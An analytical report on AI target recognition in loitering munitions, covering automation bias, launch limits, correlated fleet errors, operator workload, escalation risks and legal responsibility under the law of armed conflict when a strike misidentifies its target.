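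Experience with the task seems to help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people read brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, the size of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that operators should also practise identifying vehicles without software. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar concern, raised after an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, that automation had left pilots too little practice at flying in difficult conditions.

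Such training takes time and requires pictures in which the trainers know what every vehicle is. It can also teach the wrong lesson if the simulator's errors are unlike those in the field. If half of the simulator's labels are wrong, an operator may learn to reject software that is right 97 per cent of the time where she will be deployed. If all the wrong labels are on haystacks, she won't learn to catch mislabelled harvesters.

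### Limits set before launch

People can also limit the damage from a bad approval, or from having none, by restricting the munition's search area, search time and target types. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, the US military has restricted its autonomous weapons in all three ways.

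One of them was the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a loitering weapon that the US developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers that fire and then drive away. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in larger or longer searches.

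A simple calculation supports their concern. Suppose the launcher has already left, so that any strike would be a mistake. If the area contains 100 lorries and the software has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance that it flags at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

With 10 lorries the chance is only 18 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. A longer search has the same effect as a larger one, because more lorries drive into the area.

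Limits on target type work best when nothing else resembles the target. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that waited on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. On land, restricting the munition to launchers does not help if the software labels a lorry as a launcher.

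All of these limits cost targets. A launcher just outside the area escapes, as does one that arrives a minute after the search ends.

### Breaking off when in doubt

Designers can also make a munition abandon an attack unless certain conditions hold. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as CNAS quotes it, required a weapon to stop or request an operator's input before continuing if it could not finish an engagement in the intended time.

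Users can apply the same default to low confidence scores. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the share of targets the software finds from 95 per cent to 80, but also reduces the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags from 2 per cent to 0.5. Among the 1,000 vehicles, it then flags 8 targets and about 5 others, so 62 per cent of its flags are right instead of 32. But the threshold does not stop the software from flagging a harvester that scores 0.93 as a tank.

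If the link fails, the munition could always break off its attack, or it could continue only if the operator had already marked the target. With the second option, she could not call off the attack if a bus stopped beside the target.

Crews have to understand such safeguards. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown so that firing would take a deliberate extra step. By its account, the officer in charge before the F/A-18 shootdown ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare, but this automatically triggered the engagement. Central Command's summary instead describes an order to launch. If the group's account is right, the extra step failed because the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, what ending the standby would do.

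Breaking off an attack also requires less of the operator than steering the munition, because she only has to recognise that something is wrong. Perry World House notes that F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. An operator who tries to steer a diving munition in its last second might likewise do worse than the software.

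### Testing and certification

Testers can measure how often the software is wrong in the terrain, weather and traffic where an army will use it, and how often operators approve its mistakes there. A detector's flags can be 98 per cent right on a test range and mostly wrong in ordinary traffic. Such testing is expensive, though, and an army may have to move to a new area before anyone has tested the weapon for it.

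In *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the US Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A supplier would have to show that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to deliver a "model card", a document describing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, the system's known failures, and the uses it was not certified for. The group argues that an operator can't repair a badly trained model during an attack, so someone has to find the problems before the Pentagon buys it.

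The list of uncertified uses is probably the most valuable part. A commander who reads "not validated in snow" can act on it without understanding the model. But the paper gives no pass marks for the standards and no evidence from a trial of the scheme. A certificate issued before the contract also covers only the version tested, so a retrained model would need testing again. Certification may also lead operators to trust a weapon too much, just as the West Point cadets trusted an adviser too much after being falsely told that it was well tested.

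### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) builds on his comparison with working animals to propose "humans as handlers". A combat dog's handler works with it throughout its training. Similarly, the future handler of an opaque system would join while developers were still training it, study its data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, she would judge whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and could refuse an order to strike. Afterwards, she would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

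Wood argues that familiarity lets people sense trouble they can't explain, as when a tank commander feels that something is wrong with the vehicle. This is plausible, but he calls his account a sketch and offers no experiment to test it.

Frequent updates are a serious difficulty for the proposal, because each one can make a handler's sense of how the software behaves out of date. Kahn and colleagues give two civilian examples. Tesla drivers have received updates to their driving software with no test, only written notes that they could easily ignore. Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots. When the software activated wrongly, pilots did not respond as the company had assumed, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

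Wood would give handlers a say in retraining, but he doesn't explain how they would become familiar with the system again afterwards. An army could keep each version in service for a fixed period and have handlers work through the same difficult scenes after every update to see which answers had changed. But during that period, handlers would be using a version with faults that developers had already fixed.

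Wood has a better answer to the objection that munitions are expendable. He suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading that software into an aircraft before each mission, so that she keeps working with the same software when an aircraft is lost. This might also prevent excessive attachment. As an example of such attachment, he cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

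But a dog's handler usually sees whether the dog was right, whereas a munition's handler may see only the last frames before the explosion. Even after a hundred flights, she might have learned little about its errors. An army that uses these weapons in large numbers couldn't send every operator to work with the developers. It could more realistically train one handler per unit and give that person a veto over launches.

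### Records sent before impact

A handler or trainer needs a record that survives the strike to learn from it. The munition could transmit its pictures, labels and scores as it flies, while the ground station stores the model version, the launch settings and the operator's responses. An army could later use these records to check whether operators are approving wrong labels, or approving everything within half a second, although the records would not stop the current strike.

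CNAS wants commanders to investigate the causes of any unintended attack on noncombatants, such as inadequate testing, poor operator training or enemy interference. Without records, investigators would struggle to tell these causes apart. But transmitting records from the munition uses bandwidth and can reveal its position. Operators who expect punishment for every logged mistake may also become too reluctant to strike.

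### What still works under jamming

Jamming removes the operator's approval in flight, however well she has trained. The measures that remain are those that people have already completed or stored on board:

| Measure | After the radio link fails |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the label | Impossible for targets found in flight |
| Second source | Works only if it is on board or reported before launch |
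| Practice on wrong labels | Helps with launch decisions, but not in flight |
| Limits on area, duration and type | Remain in force, though the area limit needs working navigation |
| Breaking off by default | Works if the rule is stored on board |
| Testing and certification | Remain useful if the tests included jamming |
| Handler's familiarity | Helps with launch decisions, but not in flight |
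| Records | Launch settings survive on the ground, but the last pictures are lost |

The time limit is the most robust limit because it needs only a clock. If jamming also blocks satellite navigation, a munition may miscalculate its position and search outside its permitted area without its software detecting the error.

A rule that the munition must break off when the link fails would let an enemy protect a target by jamming the area around it. But Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that mistakes are most dangerous when communications are lost, because nobody can step in.

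### Lost targets and endangered troops

Officers can object that every added check gives the target time to escape, or to fire on their own troops. CNAS also thinks constant supervision can be impractical. It describes a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, and calculates that supervising them would take 40 operators. If the rules required that many operators, commanders might use unguided weapons instead and do more harm to civilians.

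That is a good argument against requiring approval at every step, but not against limits set before launch, which don't need an operator during the flight. Speed also doesn't always protect one's own side. The Patriot crews' quick decisions killed three allied airmen.

The downside of a slow check, like that of a cautious operator, depends largely on how common targets are. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of wrong flags but takes so long that 20 per cent of real targets escape. For every 100 flags, it prevents about 54 wrong strikes and loses about 6 targets in an area where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are targets. Where 400 are targets, it prevents about 2 wrong strikes and loses 19 targets. A commander could reasonably require the check in the first area and drop it in the second, particularly if vehicles wrongly flagged in the second were likely to be empty.

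A fuel depot or a parked aircraft is unlikely to move during the check, so an army has little excuse for skipping it. It also has little excuse when the target is a single lorry in a town, because letting one lorry escape matters little compared with the risk to civilians. Quick approval is easiest to justify when tanks are advancing across open ground that civilians have left, because delay endangers the troops facing them and almost everything the software flags will be a tank.

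Mobile missile launchers, which the US built LOCAAS to attack, are a much harder case. They may leave within minutes, can kill many people if they escape, and drive on roads full of lorries. The best check may come before the munition takes off. If other sensors have just detected a missile launch, a commander can set a small search area around the launch point and a time limit of a few minutes, and the munition can keep to both without a radio link.

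## How could single errors become large-scale failures?

Restrictions on area and time limit the harm one munition can do by mistake. But if an army launches a thousand munitions with the same software, they could make the same mistake in many places on the same day. There seems to be no well-documented public case of loitering munitions failing this way, so the evidence comes from other machines, wargames and argument.

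### Scharre's account of operational risk

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares weapons by their "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. He says it depends on the size of the warhead, the number of shots, the weapon's speed and range, and how long people take to step in.

He imagines four weapons for attacking radars with the same flaw, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. A Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone that needed approval for each strike might make one mistake before its operator stopped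 it. A reusable drone without that requirement could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre argues that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every weapon of that type, so a weapon that errs less often than a person could still be riskier to use in large numbers. People vary, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake.

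For this reason he prefers semiautonomous weapons, in which a person can notice a failure and stop it. He assumes this person has enough information to make a real decision and doesn't approve targets as a formality. If a thousand operators approve whatever label they see, the differences between them offer almost no protection, because they all pass on the same error.

### The same error across a fleet

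In a correlated failure, many systems fail together for a shared reason, such as running the same model. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions in a day, and each has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target. The expected number of wrong strikes is 20, whether or not the errors are correlated.

Suppose 1,000 munitions strike each day and an average of 20 hit wrong targets. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 4, and there will be between 16 and 24 wrong strikes on roughly two days in three. If all the munitions fail together, there are no wrong strikes on 49 days out of 50, and all 1,000 hit wrong targets on the remaining day. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is 140.

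Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. Each munition contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and each pair adds more if their errors tend to occur together. For $n$ munitions with error chance $p$ and a correlation of $r$ between every pair, the variance is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

| Correlation $r$ | Expected wrong strikes | Standard deviation |
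|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 means that if one munition has made a mistake, the chance that any other has too is 11.8 per cent instead of 2 per cent. This could happen if the software worked perfectly on five days out of six and failed 11.8 per cent of the time on the sixth, perhaps because of fog. For every 1,000 munitions used per day, the army would then have about 118 wrong strikes on the foggy day and none on the others.

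Testers could easily miss this. If they tested the munitions on five days chosen at random, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing no fog and recording no errors. They would need to test in more kinds of conditions, because firing more munitions on the same clear days would not reveal the errors.

A fault in shared software has already disabled several aircraft at once. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all failed when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The developers obviously knew about the line, but their testing had not revealed its effect on the software. The US Air Force nearly lost the aircraft, though the fault did not cause an attack.

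An army could reduce the correlation by buying different software for different munitions. If it split the 1,000 munitions into four equal groups whose failures were unrelated, the worst-case standard deviation would fall from 140 to 70. But it would have to pay for four test programmes, and operators would have to learn four sets of typical mistakes. The benefit would shrink if all four suppliers had trained their models on similar pictures.

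### One operator, many munitions

An operator can catch a shared error only if she has time to look at each target. If each munition needs a decision every $T$ seconds on average and she supervises $m$ of them, she has $T/m$ seconds per decision.

Even that overstates the time she has, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose each munition needs a decision every two minutes on average, requests arrive at random, and she takes 10 seconds to judge each one. If $\rho$ is the share of her time spent judging requests, the average wait before she starts on one is $10\rho/(2(1-\rho))$ seconds, by a standard result in queueing theory.

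| Munitions | Seconds available per decision | Average wait before she looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | 40 | 1.7 seconds |
| 6 | 20 | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 12 | 25 seconds |
| 12 | 10 | Keeps growing |
| 40 | 3 | Keeps growing |

With ten munitions, the operator has an average of 12 seconds for each 10-second decision, but because requests arrive unevenly, each waits an average of 25 seconds before she looks at it. By then a lorry may have driven away, or people may have walked up to it. With 40 munitions, she would have 400 seconds of work every two minutes. If the munitions needed her approval to strike, many would run out of power while they waited. If she were only supervising them, they would strike without her having looked.

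She could instead spend three seconds on each target, but that is barely enough to take in the scene, so she would probably approve most of what the software proposed.

A shared error can send an operator many approval requests at once. If fog makes ten munitions flag the wrong vehicles at the same moment, the last request waits 90 seconds. The operator therefore has less time for each decision when the software is making more mistakes.

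In a demonstration in Florida in January 2026, one operator commanded three strike drones, but the demonstration did not measure how well she could have caught wrong identifications. There is little public evidence about operators commanding more than three. Scharre compares the operator's role to chess, where, when he wrote, a person working with a program could play better than either alone. With only 30 to 60 seconds per move, however, the person added nothing and might even introduce errors. A munition operator may do better than this suggests, because a chess program has the whole position, while she might know about a nearby refugee column that the software has no data on.

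### Deciding whether to stop

When a munition hits the wrong vehicle, its commander needs to know whether the error was isolated or a sign of a fault in every munition of that type. This can be very difficult to determine when no one can explain why the munition chose that target.

Suppose three of the first 50 strikes turn out to be wrong. If each munition errs independently 2 per cent of the time, three or more errors in 50 strikes will occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. A commander who stops the launches may therefore be grounding weapons that are working as well as usual, perhaps while her own troops need them. But the errors may also have a shared cause, such as fog, in which case continuing could lead to many more.

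Knowing the cause would let her stop only the risky launches. If investigators found that all three vehicles were combine harvesters on wet ground, she could ban launches over wet farmland and continue elsewhere. If nobody could find what the three errors had in common, she would have to either stop all launches or let them all continue.

The harm from delay can be estimated. If the army launches 40 munitions an hour and takes six hours to confirm that the first strike was wrong, it launches another 240 in that time. On an ordinary day with a 2 per cent error rate, about 5 of these hit wrong targets, but on the foggy day about 28 do. If the munitions can fly for two and a half hours and nobody can recall them, up to 100 are still in the air when the order to stop arrives, and about 12 of those could still hit wrong targets.

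Scharre's best example of slow diagnosis is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had responded, but nobody had dealt with the cause. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. In the meantime, they made some wrong corrections. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and some indicators were faulty.

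Engineers had designed every part of that plant and could explain what each one did. A fault in a trained detector may take longer to find, because nobody wrote down what the detector should look for. But a munitions commander can stop launching before she understands the fault, an advantage the plant's operators did not have.

### False strike reports

After a strike, an army may add the pictures to the software's training data and use the number of reported hits to decide where to send more munitions. Both practices could spread an error if the strike report simply repeats the software's label. This danger is plausible, but so far there seems to be no public case of it involving loitering munitions.

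In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles with 10 targets among them, the software flags on average 9.5 targets and 19.8 other vehicles. If the army strikes all of them and records each as a destroyed target, about two-thirds of the new pictures labelled as targets will show other vehicles. Suppose retraining on these pictures doubles the share of other vehicles that the software wrongly flags, from 2 per cent to 4. In a similar area, it would then wrongly flag about 40 vehicles, and only 19 per cent of its flags would be right. The doubling is hypothetical, and a few mislabelled pictures among many correct ones might do little harm. But a test on strike pictures with the same wrong labels would not reveal any harm.

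Reports can also mislead the people who choose where to strike. In this example, headquarters would read that the army had destroyed 29 targets in an area that had contained only 10. It might conclude that the area was full of enemy vehicles and send more munitions. If ordinary traffic had returned but no new targets had arrived, the software would flag about 20 vehicles, nearly all of them wrongly. Headquarters would then receive about 20 more reports of destroyed targets, which would seem to confirm its decision.

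The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the closest real case, because operators became more confident when a second Patriot battery reported the same nonexistent missile. That mistake spread within seconds, without any retraining.

An army can break this cycle by requiring evidence other than the software's label, such as a later reconnaissance flight, before it counts a strike or uses the image to train the software. The Ukrainian operators who flew over the site of the Bakhmut attack in 2024 did something like this. Such checks take time and put more drones or people at risk, so an army short of time and resources may prefer to trust its own reports.

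### An enemy who finds a shared weakness

The 2 per cent figure in the fleet example covers only accidental errors. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately, and a method that works against one munition probably works against every identical one.

Scharre lists three kinds of interference: breaking into the software, sending it false data, and exploiting its predictable behaviour. All have precedents outside weapons. In 2015, two hackers showed they could remotely control the brakes, steering and transmission of certain cars on the road. The same year, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using trading algorithms to manipulate the market. A US regulator held his conduct partly responsible for conditions that led to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Researchers still dispute its causes.

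Armies that jam drones already exploit a weakness that many drones share. Making a fleet of munitions choose the wrong targets would go further, and the case for expecting that still rests on analogy with other systems.

People have some resistance to such tricks. As Scharre points out, a soldier who receives a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably ignore it, and a crew that receives the coordinates of its own base will suspect a mistake. An operator with a clear picture and a working link can provide the same protection.

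A good record in earlier fighting would be only weak evidence that no such flaw exists. An enemy who finds one has a reason to save it for a battle with hundreds of munitions in the air, because using it once may reveal it.

### Mistaken strikes in a crisis

A single wrong strike can have large consequences if it kills another country's soldiers during a tense standoff. Leaders may have to respond before anyone can tell them whether the attack was deliberate. Some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans use "hyperwar", for fighting too fast for people to control. CNAS (2021) warns that such speed could make it harder to manage escalation and end a war.

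In the best-known near miss, on 26 September 1983, a computerized Soviet warning system reported that the US had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. Scharre notes that Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask Washington whether it had fired, but would have had little reason to believe the answer. A government whose munition hit the wrong ship would face the same disbelief, especially if its own experts could not explain why the software chose that ship.

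*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research institute RAND, included a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. In the game, China, the US and American allies all used many autonomous systems, and RAND reported that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that countries use to calm a crisis.

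The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the moves. On advice from an AI system, China sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which made no sense to the American side. When the blockade failed, China's forces sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The US and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

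In this account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The Chinese side may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship was a minor step, but it led to the loss of a crewed submarine. In the moves described, no munition hit the wrong target. This was a single exploratory game, and other players might have chosen differently.

RAND considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines take the physical risks. A loitering munition with an attentive operator fits that description, and the Sasakawa account puts loitering weapons among the systems slow enough to allow human control. Scharre also thinks it important that a loitering munition such as the Harpy can't be reused, so launching one already amounts to a decision to use force. An army could send a reusable armed drone to patrol a border during a crisis, and a software error might then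 start the fighting.

A later wargame, reported in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did include a mistaken strike. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to the US president as an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Each team read that a new AI weapon had high or low accuracy and a well or poorly trained crew, then recommended rules for using it. The president then used the weapon regardless of their recommendations, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

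Neither the weapon's stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a significant effect on the teams' recommendations. After the misfire, their choices depended on whether China was trying to escalate or preserve the status quo. It is worrying that experts paid so little attention to how often a weapon fails, though a game with 48 teams could have missed a moderate effect.

The game cannot show how much the misfire contributed to escalation, because every team experienced it. The players also knew that the weapon had not performed as intended, which real leaders might not know in the first hours. The game therefore did not test how leaders would act under that uncertainty, which is the most dangerous part of the problem.

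*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents a less alarming view of the nuclear danger. It expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI, and argues that stability depends fundamentally on whether each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This is a good reason to doubt that one mistaken drone strike would lead to nuclear war, but there is less reason to doubt that it could lead to a conventional missile exchange like the one in RAND's game.

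After the flash crash, US regulators adopted rules that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015, exchanges halted trading more than 1,000 times. Scharre observes that no referee can stop a war this way, so armies have to build their own safeguards. An army could suspend launches after a set number of confirmed errors, but the enemy would not have to pause too. Even so, according to Breaking Defense, participants in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the US and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused or broke them.

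### More strikes without more errors

Software could also increase the harm done in a war without making any mistakes. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises an argument he developed with Yuval Shany. The laws of war permit armies to attack enemy forces but do not require them to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike more targets. Shany and Shereshevsky call this restraint, and argue that decision-support systems weaken it by producing targets much faster.

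Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 lawful targets in a year and a system that identifies 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If one civilian died for every ten strikes, the army would kill 10 civilians a year with the analysts and 1,825 with the system. Each strike might still meet the legal requirement that an attack's expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with its military advantage.

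Error rates do not measure the harm described in this argument. An army that halved its error rate but made a hundred times as many strikes could cause far more destruction than before. But Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without such software. And more targets lead to more strikes only if the army has enough weapons and people to attack them.

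In his own experiments with Shandler and Gross, Israeli personnel showed algorithm aversion, which suggests that people may slow the process down. If their reluctance helps restrain an army, explanations that overcome it could increase the number of strikes, even if every explanation is accurate.

The argument is about decision-support systems, and Wood and colleagues warn that criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. The argument does seem to apply to loitering munitions that search for targets themselves, because each one both finds a target and destroys it. It applies much less to a munition that only tracks a vehicle its operator has marked, because someone still has to find that vehicle.

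Shereshevsky suggests presuming that a software-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that people would disagree about what counts as high value, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

### People, patches and small warheads

Human forces make systematic errors too, because people share training and orders, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. The American research organisation CNA (2017) found that US forces had persistent trouble making their systems work together, which increased the risk to civilians and friendly troops. It added that autonomous systems could worsen this problem.

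The correlation between human errors is therefore above zero, and the comparison with software depends on the error rates and correlations. Suppose people choose wrong targets 4 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.01, while software does so 2 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.1. In 1,000 strikes, people would make 40 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 20. Software would average 20 errors, with a standard deviation of about 44. Software is the better choice for an army that wants the fewest mistakes over a long war, but an army that could not tolerate one day with more than 100 wrong strikes might reasonably prefer people.

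Small warheads and finite stocks limit the damage. A thousand faulty Harpies could hit at most a thousand wrong targets, whereas Scharre's example of a weapon with high damage potential is an autonomous bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs. The potential damage grows as munitions become cheaper and armies buy more of them. In a crisis, even one small warhead hitting the wrong ship may be enough to cause escalation.

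Engineers can correct a shared flaw in every munition at once, while an army has to retrain its people one by one. This is the most promising reply to the concern about shared errors, but engineers have to find a flaw before they can correct it, and they are unlikely to find them all. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorously tested ordinary code has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 errors. Correcting a trained detector usually means retraining it, which can introduce new mistakes and spread them just as quickly. An army could update a tenth of its munitions first and compare the results, but the rest would keep the known flaw in the meantime.

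## Who answers for a strike no one can explain, and what do the rules require?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on people and states. No court can try the software when a munition kills the wrong people, whether the cause is a single wrong label or a flaw shared by many munitions. The law has no special rules for loitering munitions, so lawyers apply the general rules on attacks, most of which are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

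### Duties that depend on identification

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Attackers can follow it only if they know what they are attacking, so the protocol also requires precautions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

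The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A wrong label distorts this comparison too. An operator who believes she has found a tank may accept the likely death of a bystander, but if the "tank" is a tractor, the strike brings no military advantage.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The US, Israel and Türkiye, which all make loitering munitions, have not joined the protocol, though the US reviews its weapons under its own policy.

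None of these rules sets a minimum probability that the target is military. In the earlier example with 10 targets among 1,000 vehicles, 32 per cent of the software's flags were targets, and a careful operator's check raised the share to about 70 per cent. The software's flag alone, which is usually wrong, could hardly count as verification. Whether 70 per cent is enough would depend on what other checks were feasible, and it probably isn't enough if a scout could have looked at the vehicle first.

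### A harvester labelled "tank 0.93"

Suppose a brigade is fighting in wheat country in August. One of its munitions finds a vehicle, and the operator's screen shows "tank 0.93". In the image, the vehicle is a few dozen pixels wide and half hidden by dust. The operator approves the strike after four seconds. The vehicle is a combine harvester, and the strike kills the two people in the cab.

Months earlier, the maker's tests had shown that the software often labels harvesters as tanks. The maker reported this in an appendix to the test results it sent to the army, but didn't know where the weapon would be used. The army's reviewer read only the summary, which gave an accuracy of 95 per cent, and approved the weapon. The commander who launched it knew that farmers were bringing in the harvest, but didn't know that the software often mistook harvesters for tanks.

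The operator had to know what a trained person could see in that picture, and that she was free to refuse the strike. If the picture was too poor to check the machine's identification and nothing forced her to hurry, declining to strike was feasible. Her defence is that the army gave her a confidence score that looked like near certainty and never told her how reliable it was in farmland.

The commander had much more time, so he could feasibly have done much more. The duty to verify covers people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. He had to know roughly who and what was in the search area, and which of those things the software was likely to misidentify. He could have asked about farm machinery that morning. But he could reply that an army issues weapons so that commanders don't have to investigate them before every launch.

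This reply shifts responsibility to the reviewer, who was required to know how the weapon behaved where the army meant to use it. An army that expects to fight in wheat country can foresee problems with harvesters. The reviewer had the information and did not read it, which is the clearest failure in the story.

The maker did know, but the duty to verify targets applies to those who plan or decide on attacks, and the International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies. A maker is more likely to be held liable under contract or product law, though both have limits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from lawsuits over design faults if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A maker in this position would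 presumably cite its appendix as evidence of disclosure.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and must pay compensation if they break the law, even if no one proves that a soldier had a guilty mind. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law. Here the state would have trouble calling the mistake reasonable, because its own files contained the warning. The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, but doing so leads to a payment or an apology and sends no one to prison.

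### Intent and honest mistakes

The operator's own criminal liability depends mostly on her mental state. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, examines a similar case in which an armed drone misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and its operator either authorises the attack or fails to stop it.

The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to attack and knew the facts that made the victims civilians. An operator who believes she is looking at a tank doesn't know those facts. Coco concludes that in most cases an operator who trusted the machine's wrong identification would lack this knowledge, and therefore intent.

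Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, because the court asks only whether the accused really made it, but judges may suspect that she is lying if it is very unreasonable. She would have no defence if she had thought she was attacking a different civilian.

Prosecutors have a few ways around this, but none is easy. Judges have sometimes treated an attack's indiscriminate nature as evidence of intent, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area. Coco also discusses a proposal to count wilful blindness as knowledge. Someone is wilfully blind if she realises a fact is very probably true and avoids confirming it so that she can deny knowing. The court has not adopted this reading. Even if it did, an operator who avoided looking closely might still not have intended to hit civilians.

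A separate war crime covers attacks on lawful targets that cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The court's rules require that the accused actually judged the harm to be excessive, so the crime would not seem to fit an operator who never considered the people standing around a real tank. Coco expects that an operator influenced by automation bias will usually not have made that judgement.

### Recklessness, negligence and two kinds of bias

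Other courts have accepted less than full intent. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I includes recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this broader definition. According to Coco, this definition would still exclude operators who had no reason to doubt the machine, but could include those who foresaw an error and had reasons to be more careful.

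How much an operator foresaw depends partly on what her army had told her. If she knows two-thirds of the flags in her area are wrong and approves one without looking, she has accepted that she will probably hit the wrong vehicle. Approving one quickly looks much more like the ordinary risk of war if she knows 97 per cent are right.

It also matters how the operator came to defer to the software. Her automation bias is weak if she doesn't look for evidence against the label, and strong if she has seen such evidence and follows the label anyway. Coco does not use these terms, but his definition of automation bias includes both cases, since it covers contrary information that is already available as well as information that someone would have to search for. In the harvester case, an operator with weak bias never zooms in, while one with strong bias notices a wide cutting bar where a tank's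 tracks should be and decides that the software must be right.

| What the law requires | Weak bias: she did not look | Strong bias: she saw and overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty if she honestly believed it was a tank |
| Recklessness | Guilty only if she knew the label might well be wrong | Probably guilty if she still had doubts |
| Negligence | Guilty if a reasonable operator would have looked | Probably guilty if the evidence was clear |

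Even strong automation bias may not amount to recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk. If a confidence score of 0.93 removed all of an operator's doubt, she was no longer aware of the risk. The law's usual tests therefore favour the operator who trusts the machine most. An operator trained to doubt the machine's label is easier to convict than one without that training, which is perverse if the aim is to have careful operators.

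Negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk. Under the US Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, a person is negligent if their failure to notice the risk was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence offence for crimes committed with automated or autonomous weapons, or even strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. Sentences could be lower than for intentional crimes.

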